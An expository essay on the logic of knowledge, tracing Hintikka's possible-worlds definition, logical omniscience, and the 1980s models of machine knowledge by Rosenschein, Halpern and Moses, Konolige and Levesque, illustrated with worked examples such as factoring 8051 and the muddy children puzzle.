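# Implicit and Explicit Knowledge: What an Agent's Observations Settle and What It Can Deduce

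## 1962 to 1975: knowledge as truth in every world the agent cannot rule out

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief. One of its oldest difficulties is that a person can have all the information that settles a question and still not know the answer. For example, the number 8051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but few people who read the number could name them.

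In a high school contest around 1960, Carl Pomerance, who later devised one of the fastest methods for factoring large numbers, had five minutes to factor 8051 without a pocket calculator. Pomerance (1996) recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that he was sure he could try every divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

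Logicians now say that Pomerance knew the factors implicitly as soon as he read the question but never knew them explicitly. Hector Levesque introduced these terms in the 1980s, but the theory of implicit knowledge is older. It grew out of work by G. H. von Wright in the early 1950s and took its lasting form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

### Worlds the agent cannot rule out

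Hintikka's idea was that someone who lacks information has several possibilities to consider. The standard textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a person walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Among the worlds the walker cannot rule out, London is sunny in some and rainy in others, but San Francisco is sunny in all of them. So the walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is sunny in London. A reliable report of sunshine in London would add to the walker's knowledge by ruling out the worlds where it is raining there.

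The definition follows directly. Write Kφ for "the agent knows that φ", where φ is any sentence. Then:

> Kφ is true in a world w exactly when φ is true in every world compatible with the information the agent has in w.

Hintikka kept to this picture all his life. In 1969 he described any attribution of knowledge or belief as dividing the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not (quoted in Rendsvig and Symons 2019, *Notes to Epistemic Logic*). His vocabulary changed, however. In 1962 he worked with "model sets", partial descriptions of worlds, and he later preferred "scenarios", complaining that the philosophers' talk of worlds was "a symptom of intellectual megalomania".

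Most computer scientists and economists now read "compatible with the agent's information" as "indistinguishable from the actual world". Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent when the agent has the same information in both, and Kφ means that φ is true in every world indistinguishable from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces this reading to Daniel Lehmann in 1984 and notes an equivalent framework by the economist Robert Aumann in 1976, both later than Hintikka's book. An agent who cannot distinguish a world with rain in London from one with sun there still understands that the two differ, but lacks the information to tell which is actual.

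### A model with four worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a very small but complete model, in which Zoe wonders what is in her yard. Let p stand for "there is a hen in the yard" and q for "there is a dog in the yard". Each can be true or false, so there are four worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears well. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks, so she observes whether p is true but nothing about q.

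| World | Hen (p) | Dog (q) | What Zoe hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | clucking |
| w2 | yes | no | clucking |
| w3 | no | yes | silence |
| w4 | no | no | silence |

The last column sorts the worlds into two groups, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Zoe can tell the groups apart, but not the worlds within a group.

If w2 is the actual world, with a hen and no dog, Zoe knows whatever is true in both w1 and w2. The other two worlds do not matter. There is a hen in both, so Kp is true. There is a dog in w1 but not in w2, so she knows neither q nor its negation. "There is a hen or a dog" is true in both, so she knows that too. The same rule applies to sentences about her own knowledge. Kp is true in both worlds, so she knows that she knows p. She does not know q in either world, so she knows that she does not know it.

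Suppose instead that the hen and the dog always go out together, so p and q always have the same truth value. A modeller represents this by deleting w2 and w3, where they differ. That leaves w1, with both animals, and w4, with neither. Zoe can tell these apart because she hears clucking in w1 and silence in w4. If w1 is the actual world, her group now contains only w1. The dog is there in w1, so Kq is true.

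Zoe now knows that the dog is there, though it has not made a sound. A real person in her position would have to reason that she can hear the hen and the two always go out together, so the dog must be there. The model has no stored premise, no rule of inference, and no moment at which she draws the conclusion. The modeller removed two worlds, and by the definition of K, Zoe knows whatever is true in every world that remains. She therefore also counts as knowing the regularity itself, K(p ↔ q), even if she has never thought about it.

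### The S5 principles

An agent cannot distinguish two worlds in which it has the same information. Every world is therefore indistinguishable from itself, and if w is indistinguishable from v, then v is indistinguishable from w. If the agent cannot tell w from v and cannot tell v from u, it also cannot tell w from u. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C, from which two players take one each and leave the third face down. There are six possible deals, and a player who holds A cannot tell apart the two deals that give her A. Any relation based on having the same information sorts the worlds into separate groups, as Zoe's hearing does.

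Five principles then hold for K. Logicians call the system S5, a name that survives from the early history of modal logic.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ | An agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ | The definition of K alone |
| Generalisation | If φ is true in every world, so is Kφ | An agent knows whatever is true throughout the model | The definition of K alone |
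| Truth | Kφ → φ | What an agent knows is true | Each world is indistinguishable from itself |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | An agent who knows φ knows that she knows it | The relation carries over from w to v to u |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | An agent who does not know φ knows that she does not | The relation carries over and also runs both ways |

To prove negative introspection, suppose that Zoe does not know φ. Then φ is false in some world u of her group. She cannot distinguish u from any other world in the group, so she does not know φ in any of them, and therefore she knows that she does not know it. Together with ordinary propositional logic, the five principles are enough to derive every formula that holds in all models of this kind.

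Hintikka did not accept all five. He used a different relation between worlds, in which the alternatives to an agent's present state are the states where the agent knows at least as much as now. He therefore rejected negative introspection. Suppose Zoe looks out of the window and sees that there is no dog. Her later state is an alternative to her earlier one, since she has lost no knowledge, but the earlier state is not an alternative to the later one, since in it she knows less. Before she looks, she does not know that the dog is absent. But in one of her alternatives she does know it, so she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. Without negative introspection, the logic is close to a weaker system called S4. Timothy Williamson has since attacked positive introspection too, for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation.

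These disagreements are partly about which relation "knows" refers to. If it is meant to cover everything that counts as knowledge, Hintikka's doubts are reasonable, and most philosophers find negative introspection very demanding. If K is only meant to represent what an agent's observations settle, and two worlds are indistinguishable when the agent's observations are the same in both, S5 follows from the definition.

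### Logical omniscience

Unlike the other three, distribution and generalisation hold whatever relation one puts between the worlds, so no weakening of S5 along Hintikka's lines removes them. They commit the theory to logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she knows. Logical omniscience comes in several forms, each of which follows from the definition of K in a line or two.

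- The agent knows every tautology. A tautology is true in all worlds, so it is true in all the worlds she cannot rule out, however long it is and however little time she has.
- The agent knows every consequence of what she knows. If φ entails ψ, then no world makes φ true and ψ false. An agent who knows φ has only worlds left in which φ is true, and ψ is true in all of those. The argument is the same if she starts from twenty premises.
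- The agent knows every equivalent of what she knows. If φ and ψ are true in exactly the same worlds, there is no world by which K could separate them.

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven such conditions, one of which is that an agent who knows a conjunction knows both halves. Another, that an agent knows all consequences of what it knows, implies the rest.

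Pomerance's contest problem is an example of every form. Truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so under K every agent knows that 8051 = 83 × 97, including agents who have never seen the number. Pomerance also read that the number on his paper was 8051, which could have been otherwise. This entails that the number on his paper was divisible by 83, so he knew that too. "The number on the paper is 8051" is true in exactly the same worlds as "the number on the paper is 83 × 97", so in this model knowing one is knowing the other.

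Worse, the model cannot represent someone discovering a mathematical fact. It treats learning as ruling out worlds, but 8051 has the same factors in every world, so when a student finally spots the difference of squares, she has no worlds to rule out. In the model, her knowledge is the same before and after the discovery. The model also cannot represent her wondering, during the five minutes before she spots it, whether 8051 might be prime.

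The gap also shows up in less mathematical cases, such as the muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues analyse at length. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if her own forehead is muddy. Suppose that exactly two children, Alice and Bob, are muddy. Alice sees Bob's mud and is left with two worlds, one in which only Bob is muddy and one in which both are. If only Bob were muddy, he would have seen no mud on anyone else and answered "Yes" to the first question. He answers "No", which rules out that world. By the definition of K, Alice now knows that she is muddy, and in the puzzle's solution she says so the second time the father asks. Fagin and colleagues add that a child who was not particularly bright might have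 all this information and still not work out the answer. To answer "Yes", Alice has to compute that she knows, and the definition assumes that she can.

### Hintikka's first answer: a reading of K

Hintikka saw the problem in 1962, although the phrase "logical omniscience" came later. He kept the logic but argued that its rules do not describe what people actually have in mind, so someone can, without contradiction, know some premises and not know a conclusion that follows from them.

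Hintikka proposed that the rules describe which statements a person can defend. If someone says he knows certain things, and another person shows him, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from them, it would be irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q is true. Hintikka called such a statement "indefensible", and he took a step from Kp to Kq in his logic to mean that "I know p but I do not know q" is indefensible.

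Roderick Chisholm objected that the word is misapplied. If a student has not worked out the factors of 8051, the statement "she does not know the factors" is true, and there is nothing wrong with it. Any fault lies with the student, for not drawing the consequences.

Jago goes further and asks whether the proposal explains the rules at all. If "indefensible" depends on arguments that the person would accept, it does not match the logic. Almost anyone will accept, with little or no argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but this is not a truth of logic, so the logic does not imply that everyone knows it. Conversely, some sentences that do follow are too long for anyone to read, and a logician who rejects some classical rule will reject certain classical proofs. Requiring only that a proof exists, whether or not the person would accept it, restores the match. But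 then the explanation of why Kp yields Kq is that q is provable from p, which was the thing to be explained. Jago quotes Max Hocutt's verdict that epistemic logic so understood is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of knowledge claims.

This seems right as a criticism of defensibility, but it has much less force against a plainer option that Hintikka also offered in section 2.10 of the book, which is to read Kq as "q follows from what the agent knows". Under that reading it is no problem that K obeys the laws of logic, since "follows from" obviously does, and omniscience is no longer a claim about anybody's mind. Pomerance did not know the factors, but they followed from what he knew. Fagin and colleagues take nearly the same view when they say that their principles are reasonable if "knows φ" means that φ follows from the agent's information. They ascribe knowledge in this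 sense even to the wires in a computer. However, this reading leaves the ordinary notion of knowledge, the one that determines what a student can write on an answer sheet, without a logic of its own.

### Hintikka's second answer: worlds where logic fails

By 1975 Hintikka wanted more than a change of reading. His paper from that year, republished as Hintikka and Hintikka (1989), *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated*, sets out the difficulty as four statements that cannot all be true: (1) a person knows something exactly when it is true in every world they leave open; (2) people sometimes know φ but not ψ, although φ implies ψ; (3) the truths of logic are the sentences true in every possible world; and (4) every world a person leaves open is logically possible.

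Jago defends the second statement with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from which mathematicians surely learned something. His example answers the objection that deduction never yields anything new because the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. Hintikka also accepted the second statement, and he rejected the last. People who do not work out all the consequences of what they know may have to consider "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". If the worlds the student cannot rule out include one where 8051 is prime, she does not know that it is composite, and the definition of K can stay the same.

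Max Cresswell had already tried one account of what such a world is, and Hintikka and Hintikka cite papers of his from 1970 and 1972 that alter the truth conditions for negation. In Cresswell's nonclassical worlds, words such as "not" and "and" have different meanings, so a sentence that looks like a contradiction can be true without anything impossible happening. Cresswell conceded that this no more makes a contradiction possible than "calling birds 'pigs' shews us how pigs could fly". Jago has a good reply. First-year logic students can easily tell the standard meaning of "and" from a deviant one, so they could rule out all of Cresswell's worlds and would then know every tautology, which they don't.

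Hintikka's own construction treats a sentence with "everyone" and "someone" as a game in which two players take turns drawing individuals from an urn, one trying to make the sentence true and the other trying to make it false. The contents of the urn stay the same from draw to draw in a normal world but change partway through in an impossible one. Veikko Rantala worked out the formal models.

A small case, adapted from one of Jago's, shows the effect. The urn holds Ann and Ben. Ann knows herself and Ben, while Ben knows only himself. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws, and it is true because of Ann. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three. It is false in the normal world because Ben knows only himself, and he does not know Ann. But if Ann vanishes from the urn before the third draw, the last person drawn must be Ben, whom both of them know, so the longer sentence is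 true. The two urns agree on every sentence that needs at most two draws. Someone who can only think two draws ahead cannot notice that Ann vanishes from one of them, so she cannot rule out that world. A sentence's depth is the number of nested draws it requires, and Hintikka measured a person's logical competence by the depth she can handle. Such a person knows those consequences that hold in every world that looks normal down to that depth.

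This reduces omniscience only a little. A sentence without "everyone" or "someone" involves no draws, so a changing urn doesn't affect it. Every agent therefore still knows every tautology of propositional logic and every propositional consequence of what she knows, including those that would take years to check.

Jago's other objection is that depth is a poor measure of competence. A mathematician who has just proved a theorem of depth n must be able to handle depth n, or she could not have understood what she proved. But then every world she leaves open looks normal down to depth n, and she counts as knowing every shallower theorem that follows from what she knows, however remote from her own work. If one says instead that her competence is lower than n, the number no longer reflects what she can do. The contest problem illustrates the same objection, since "It has a divisor other than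 1 and itself" needs the same number of draws for 15 as for 8051.

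## The 1980s: information carried by a state, and sentences stored in memory

In the 1980s, the main users of Hintikka's plainer reading of K, on which an agent "knows" whatever follows from its information, were people who built robots and computer networks. They wanted to say that a sensor knows the door is open, or that one computer knows another has received a message, so they needed a definition that works for something without a mind. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe two such definitions. Some researchers judged what a machine knows by the sentences and other data structures in its memory. Others judged it by the information the machine's state carries, whether or not anything in memory expresses that information.

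The leading advocates of the two definitions were colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California. Kurt Konolige modelled a machine's beliefs as stored sentences, and Stanley Rosenschein argued that a machine can know things without storing any sentences.

### Rosenschein's machines without sentences

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, argues that artificial intelligence had a very limited conception of what it is for a machine to know something. On the usual view, a machine knows a fact if it encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if such a sentence follows, by the rules of some logic, from others it encodes. In his alternative, which he called situated automata, what a machine knows depends on how its state relates to the state of its surroundings over time. The engineer uses logic to analyse the machine, which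 need not contain any logic itself.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, treat the agent and its environment as two machines, each of which changes state in response to signals from the other. Their definition of knowledge applies to any component x of the agent, down to a single wire:

> x carries the information that p in a state s of the world exactly when p is true in every state in which x has the same value as in s.

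This is Hintikka's K, with "cannot tell the two worlds apart" spelled out as "has the same value in both". In the example of Zoe's yard, we can replace Zoe with a microphone and a wire that goes high whenever the microphone picks up clucking. The wire is high only when there is a hen in the yard, so a high wire carries the information that the hen is there. If the hen and the dog always go out together, a high wire also carries the information that the dog is there. An engineer who notices this can connect the wire to a motor that shuts the gate when the dog is in the yard, and the machine will act correctly on a fact it has no symbol for.

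In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) point out that knowledge in this sense obeys all the principles of S5 even though the machine stores no formulas. They also analyse a circuit by treating each component as an agent and tracing the information from one to the next. An AND gate's output is high only when both its inputs are. If a high signal on one input carries the information that p, and a high signal on the other carries the information that q, then a high output carries the information that p and q are both true. A delay element repeats its input one tick later, so if a high input carries the information that p, a high output carries the information that p was true one tick ago. The paper also introduces Rex, a programming language for building circuits whose informational properties the designer can prove.

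So the designer still does some deduction, but in advance. According to Wooldridge and Jennings's survey *Intelligent Agents* (1995), the designer specifies the agent in a logic of knowledge and then compiles the specification into a digital machine. The machine manipulates no symbols, and the designer can prove a limit on its response time.

Logical omniscience does little harm here, because nobody supposes that a wire has thought of everything it carries. The definition can still capture something like the gap between having information and having worked it out. Suppose a register in the machine holds the number 8051. The register then carries the information that its number is composite. But to ring a bell for composite numbers, the machine needs a single wire that is high exactly when the number is composite, and a circuit has to do the arithmetic that sets that wire. Until someone builds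 the circuit, the register carries the information but the bell can't use it. This account covers only questions that the designer foresaw, and doesn't explain how an agent could reason its way to an answer to a new question.

### Runs and local states

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses applied the same definition to networks of computers that exchange messages. Rosenschein and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had each suggested the definition to them. Engineers who design such networks often say things like "once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived". Halpern and Moses (1990) observe in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, however, that formal proofs about networks had avoided the word "knows", and that difficult combinatorics had obscured the intuitive argument.

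Their model starts from a run, which is a complete description of one way the network could behave from time 0 onwards. A point is a run together with a time. At each point, every processor has a local history, consisting of the state it started in and the messages it has sent and received so far, along with its clock readings if it has a clock. The processor's view is whatever the modeller counts as available to it at that point. It may be the whole history or only part of it, but two points with the same history must give the same view. The modeller identifies the system with the set of all its possible runs. Then:

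> A processor knows φ at a point exactly when φ is true at every point of the system where the processor has the same view.

Suppose the receiver's program acknowledges a packet only after the packet arrives. Then the packet has arrived at every point where the sender's history contains the acknowledgement, so the sender knows that it has arrived. If someone rewrites the program to acknowledge packets in advance, the system gains runs in which the sender gets the acknowledgement but the packet is lost. A sender with exactly the same history as before then no longer knows that the packet arrived, because what an agent knows in a given state depends on which runs are possible.

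Fagin, Halpern and Vardi use a close relative of this model, in which a global state consists of the state of the environment and the local state of each component. They call the resulting notion of knowledge "external". It is meant for the system's designer to reason with, and a component cannot use it to answer questions. Halpern and Moses likewise speak of "ascribing" knowledge to processors and do not claim that theirs is the only correct way to do it. They say that for some purposes it would be more interesting to count a processor as knowing only what appears explicitly in its database.

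Studying knowledge that nobody computes is useful for showing that something is impossible. Halpern and Moses take up a puzzle about two generals on separate hills who will win only if they attack together, and who can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it gets through. A cannot tell that it did, so A does not know that B knows the plan. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also gets through, but B cannot tell that it did. Each message that arrives adds one more layer of "A knows that B knows that A knows". To attack safely, the generals need every layer at once, which Halpern and Moses call common knowledge, and no finite number of messages can supply that. More intelligent generals would do no better, because K already includes everything a general could deduce from his history.

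The exact properties of this knowledge depend on how the system works. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob, who observe their surroundings once and then only talk to each other, never lying or forgetting. In S5, Alice can be ignorant of whether it is raining in San Francisco and still know that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob doesn't know that it is not. That is impossible for these robots. If it were dry, neither would have information about the weather, yet Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know that it is raining", and she would deduce that it is dry. Since two robots with no information about the weather can't discover it just by talking to each other, Alice can rule out the dry case. She therefore knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she is ignorant.

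We can replace the rain with the statement that the communication line from Alice to Bob is working. Alice sends "Hello" and it arrives, so Bob knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived, but she knows that if it did, Bob knows the line works, and that if it did not, he cannot tell that the line is down. This state of knowledge was impossible for the rain, but it is possible here because whether the line works affects which messages get through. Fagin and colleagues conclude that S5 is the complete logic of knowledge for some kinds of system, while other kinds need further axioms.

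### Konolige's stock of sentences

Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* (1984) opens with a story about two chess programs. One asks whether the other knows the rules of chess, and it does. Chess is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the rules determine whether White can force a win. The programs therefore agree that anyone who knows the rules knows whether White can force a win, and that there is no reason to play. Yet no computer could search all the lines of play to find out. According to Konolige, the programs mistakenly treat agents as logically omniscient, as the possible-worlds model does.

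Konolige had sketched his alternative in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) and developed it in his Stanford thesis, *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). As his SRI colleague Robert Moore describes it in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), an agent has an initial set of beliefs in some internal language and a process of deduction that derives some of their consequences, but not necessarily all. Konolige arrived at this model by looking at the robot planning programs of the time. Such a program typically contained a list of sentences about the world and a procedure that tried to derive an answer from them when another part of the program queried it.

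The formal model consists of a set of base sentences, where Riccardo Pucella's logic would later put an agent's observations, and a set of deduction rules. Each rule must be computable, take a limited number of premises, and be sound, meaning it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The agent believes every sentence it can derive from the base sentences by applying the rules any number of times.

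In this model, Zoe needs more than her hearing to know about the dog. Suppose her base sentences are "There is a hen in the yard" and "If there is a hen in the yard, there is a dog in the yard". If her rules include modus ponens, which takes "A" and "if A then B" to "B", she believes that there is a dog. If they don't, she doesn't believe it, although it follows from what she believes. Her beliefs are still closed under her own rules, meaning that applying the rules again yields nothing new. The model avoids logical omniscience because beliefs can be closed under a weak set of rules without being closed under logic.

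Konolige distinguishes three reasons an agent may fail to draw a conclusion. It may lack the time or memory, like the chess programs. It may lack a rule, like an algebra student who cannot solve x + a = b because nobody has taught him to subtract the same number from both sides. Or it may have everything it needs but ignore a belief that it mistakenly thinks is irrelevant.

### Weak rules in place of limited effort

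This model can easily represent an agent that lacks a rule, but representing one that lacks time looks much harder. Limiting the agent's beliefs to what it can derive in, say, five steps would have no effect, because the belief set has to be closed under the rules. Whatever the agent derives in five steps is a belief, which can then serve as a premise for another five steps, and so on without end.

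Konolige's solution is to write the amount of work into the sentences themselves. In his treatment of chess, a sentence gives the value of a position for a player (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) together with the depth of the search behind that value. It also records whether the search went all the way to the end of the game or relied on an estimate. The rules work as follows:

- A finished game has its actual value, at depth 0.
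- The agent may also assign any position an estimated value, at depth 0.
- If it is the player's turn, the value of a position is the highest value among the positions that can come next.
- If it is the opponent's turn, it is the lowest.
- In the last two cases, the depth is one more than the greatest depth among the next positions.

With these rules an agent could derive the true value of the opening position, given unlimited time. Konolige then restricts the two rules that look ahead so that they apply only if the resulting depth is at most some number N. The agent then cannot look deeper than N, however long it applies its rules.

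In his example, Black is to move in a position with three possible continuations. Two of them count as finished games that White has won. In the third, White can choose between a draw and a win, so its value for White is 1, at depth 1. All three of Black's options are therefore worth 1 to White, so the original position is also worth 1, at depth 2. An agent with N equal to 2 or more believes that White wins from the original position. An agent with N equal to 1 does not, though it knows the same rules and could judge the third continuation correctly.

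Konolige says that the trick exactly matches any procedure that follows each line of reasoning up to a fixed limit, regardless of its work on other lines. It does not in general match a procedure with one overall limit, such as a thousand steps shared among all the questions it is considering. What such an agent believes depends on how it divides the steps, so the model is only an approximation. He accepts this because closure keeps the logic simple. If one set of sentences yields another by the agent's rules, then an agent who believes the first set believes the second. An observer who knows the rules can therefore apply them directly, without simulating the agent's working memory and its list of things to try next. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) later built a logic of belief in which the agent's mechanism is a finite computation, and compared it in detail with Konolige's.

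The rules can also describe one agent's opinion of another's reasoning. Konolige adapts an old puzzle that resembles the muddy children puzzle. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisers, tells them that at least one dot is white, and asks each in turn what colour his own dot is. The first two say they don't know. In the usual version, the third then works out that his dot is white. In Konolige's version, he says that he doesn't know either, but would if the second man were wiser.

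To see what the second man missed, suppose that the third man's dot is black. A wise man in the second man's place would then have said that his own dot was white, by the same reasoning as in the muddy children puzzle. If his dot were black too, the first man would have seen two black dots and known his own colour, but the first man said he did not know.

This argument starts from something the first man does not know. Konolige therefore changes one of the rules that the third man attributes to the second, the rule for handling "not", so that it no longer applies to sentences about belief. The second man can still work out what the first man believes, but he can't use the first man's ignorance, so the third man can no longer infer anything from the second man's failure to name a colour. A possible-worlds model can't represent this explanation, because every agent in it reasons perfectly and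 assumes that every other agent does too.

### What happens when the rules are complete

Konolige also proved that his model contains the possible-worlds model as a limiting case. He calls a model saturated when an agent's rules are strong enough to derive every logical consequence, and the rules it attributes to other agents, and those it thinks they attribute to others, and so on to any depth, are equally strong. For every logic of belief in the possible-worlds tradition, there is a version of the deduction model whose saturated form has exactly the same theorems.

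| What the logic assumes | Konolige's logic, with complete rules | Equivalent possible-worlds logic |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs may be false, and the agent need not know its own beliefs | BK | K, which has only distribution and generalisation |
| Beliefs may be false, and the agent believes that it believes what it does | BS4 | Weak S4 |
| Beliefs may be false, and the agent is right about both what it believes and what it does not | BS5 | Weak S5, which is S5 without the truth principle |
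| Whatever the agent knows is true | KT | T |
| Truth and positive introspection | KS4 | S4 |
| Truth and both kinds of introspection | KS5 | S5 |

The last row connects the two SRI programmes. S5 is the logic of a wire that stores nothing and also of an agent that stores sentences and derives everything that follows from them, including facts about its own knowledge. No formula built with the knowledge operator distinguishes the two. An engineer can therefore use S5 without deciding whether the machine stores sentences. The differences appear only with reasoners that fail to derive some of what follows from their stored sentences.

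The two models still treat belief as a relation to different things. Konolige imagines that John believes White has a forced win in chess. In the possible-worlds model, if John is right, his belief is the same as believing any trivial tautology. If he is wrong, what he believes is true in no possible world, so he counts as believing everything. In the deduction model, John's belief is a relation to a particular sentence, so equivalent sentences can be different beliefs.

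### Reasoning that takes time

In *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990), Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis thought that the deduction model still idealised too much. They said that most logics of reasoning describe a "final tray" into which every conclusion eventually drops, and leave out when and how it gets there. They put Konolige in this group because an agent in his model has all the conclusions its rules allow, and the model doesn't account for the effort of reaching them.

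Their own step logic assigns beliefs to numbered steps. An agent may believe "A" at step 5, "if A then B" at step 8, and "B" only at some later step. New observations can arrive at any step. The agent also has a belief about what step it is now, which it must drop at the next step because it is no longer true. The agent can therefore lose conclusions as well as gain them.

This matters especially when an agent reasons from its own ignorance. Moore had considered someone who concludes that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. In step logic the agent can't check what it fails to know at the current step, because the check takes a step and adds a new belief. It can only notice at step i that it did not believe "I have a brother" at step i − 1, and conclude at step i + 1 that it has none. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran a solution of this kind on a computer. Their agents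 can also notice a direct contradiction among their beliefs and repair it, while in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence.

In *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* (1991), Elgot-Drapkin applied the method to the king's advisers. Time matters in this puzzle too, because an adviser can learn from how long the others have been silent. Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis (1995), in *Thinking takes time*, recast the approach as a modal logic in which each step of reasoning takes time. The drawback of this realism is that a modeller who wants to know what an agent believes has to specify a time, and in general has to follow the reasoning step by step to find out.

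### Levesque's two operators

Rosenschein's definition covers what a state settles and Konolige's covers what an agent can derive, but neither provides separate symbols for the two that can appear in the same formula. Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) introduced such symbols. Bα means that the agent explicitly believes α, or actively holds it to be true. Lα means that the agent implicitly believes α, or that α follows from what it believes. Wooldridge and Jennings describe the explicit beliefs as a relatively small set, and the implicit beliefs as an infinite set that includes all the logical consequences of the explicit ones.

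Halpern and Moses at first used "implicit knowledge" to mean the knowledge that a group would have if its members pooled what they know. They later renamed this "distributed knowledge" to avoid a clash with the sense used here.

Levesque defines B using situations rather than stored sentences. Situations are like possible worlds except that they may be incomplete or contradictory. For each simple sentence p, a situation may support the truth of p, the falsity of p, neither, or both. A situation that supports neither is partial, and one that supports both is incoherent. A situation supports the truth of "not α" if it supports the falsity of α, and it supports the truth of "α or β" if it supports the truth of at least one of them. A possible world is a situation that, for every simple sentence, supports either its truth or its falsity, but not both.

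The agent has a set of situations, those that might be the actual one as far as its explicit beliefs go. Then:

> Bα is true when every situation in the agent's set supports the truth of α.
>
> Lα is true when α is true in every possible world compatible with some situation in the set.

A world is compatible with a situation if it agrees with everything the situation supports and settles the rest as true or false. No world is compatible with an incoherent situation, so incoherent situations affect B but not L.

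It follows that Bα ⊃ Lα is valid, where ⊃ means "if … then", so an agent implicitly believes whatever it explicitly believes. If every situation in the set supports α, then α is also true in every compatible world, because filling in a situation's gaps never removes anything it already supports. The converse fails, and Levesque shows how far it fails with four sets of formulas. The formulas in each set can all be true together, though a standard possible-worlds model rules this out.

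| Formulas that can be true together | What they describe | A situation that makes them true |
|---|---|---|
| Bp, B(p ⊃ q), ¬Bq | The agent does not draw a simple conclusion | Supports p as both true and false, silent on q |
| ¬B(p ∨ ¬p) | The agent does not believe a logical truth | Silent on p |
| Bp, ¬B(p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q)) | The agent believes p but not something logically equivalent to p | Supports p as true, silent on q |
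| Bp, B¬p, ¬Bq | The agent contradicts itself without believing everything | Supports p as both true and false, silent on q |

For each row, we can take the agent's set to contain only the situation in the last column. The top row is the least obvious. "If p then q" amounts to "not p, or q". The situation supports "not p", so it supports the conditional without supporting q.

That example also shows a weakness. The agent fails to draw the conclusion only because it leaves open a situation in which p is both true and false. If every situation in the set is coherent, any situation that supports both p and "not p, or q" must also support q. More generally, an agent who explicitly believes p and "if p then q" must explicitly believe "q, or else p is both true and false". This is a strange way to describe a student who has not yet put two premises together. Like Hintikka's impossible worlds, it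 explains a failure to reason by assuming that the agent leaves open something impossible.

### Relevance and speed

Explicit belief is closed only under a logic weaker than classical logic. Levesque proved that Bα ⊃ Bβ is valid exactly when α entails β in relevance logic, which Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap had developed to exclude inferences whose premises have nothing to do with their conclusions. In classical logic, a contradiction about p entails any sentence q, and any sentence p entails "q or not q". Neither holds in relevance logic, and in Levesque's logic incoherent situations block the first inference and partial situations block the second. In relevance logic "p and q" still entails p, and p still entails "p or q", so Levesque's agent always draws those conclusions.

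Levesque's other reason for wanting such a logic was speed. Suppose the knowledge base and the question are both in conjunctive normal form, meaning each is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is a list of simple sentences or their negations joined by "or". Then comparing clauses is enough to test whether an agent who explicitly believes the knowledge base must also explicitly believe the answer. The agent must believe it if every clause in the question contains all the members of some clause in the knowledge base, and not otherwise.

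Suppose the knowledge base consists of the clauses "p" and "not p, or q". The question "not p, or q, or r" contains every member of the clause "not p, or q", so the answer is yes. The question "q" contains neither clause, so the answer is no, even though q follows by modus ponens. This test takes time at most proportional to the length of the knowledge base times the length of the question. Deciding implicit belief is co-NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case.

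However, the result covers only sentences already in this form. Rewriting an arbitrary sentence as a list of clauses can make it exponentially longer, so some of the work may just move to the rewriting step.

### Whether stored sentences cut too finely

Levesque objected that in models like Konolige's, where explicit belief is just membership in a set of sentences, an agent can believe "a or b" without believing "b or a", because these are different strings of symbols. Yet the two seem to differ only in notation, not in what the agent believes. Requiring the set to contain both or neither would solve the problem, but one would need a reason to impose that requirement and not others. Levesque's semantics provides a reason, because any situation that supports "a or b" also supports "b or a", so an agent that believes one also believes the other.

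The objection is strong against a bare list of sentences, but Konolige has a good reply, because an agent in his model believes whatever its rules derive from the list. The standard rules for "or" derive "b or a" from "a or b" almost at once. One rule splits the premise into two cases, a and b, and another splits the conclusion into the same two parts, so each case matches. Any agent with these two rules believes both sentences or neither. An agent can believe one without the other only if it lacks one of the rules, and a modeller who leaves out a basic rule for "or" presumably means to describe an agent that does not fully understand the word.

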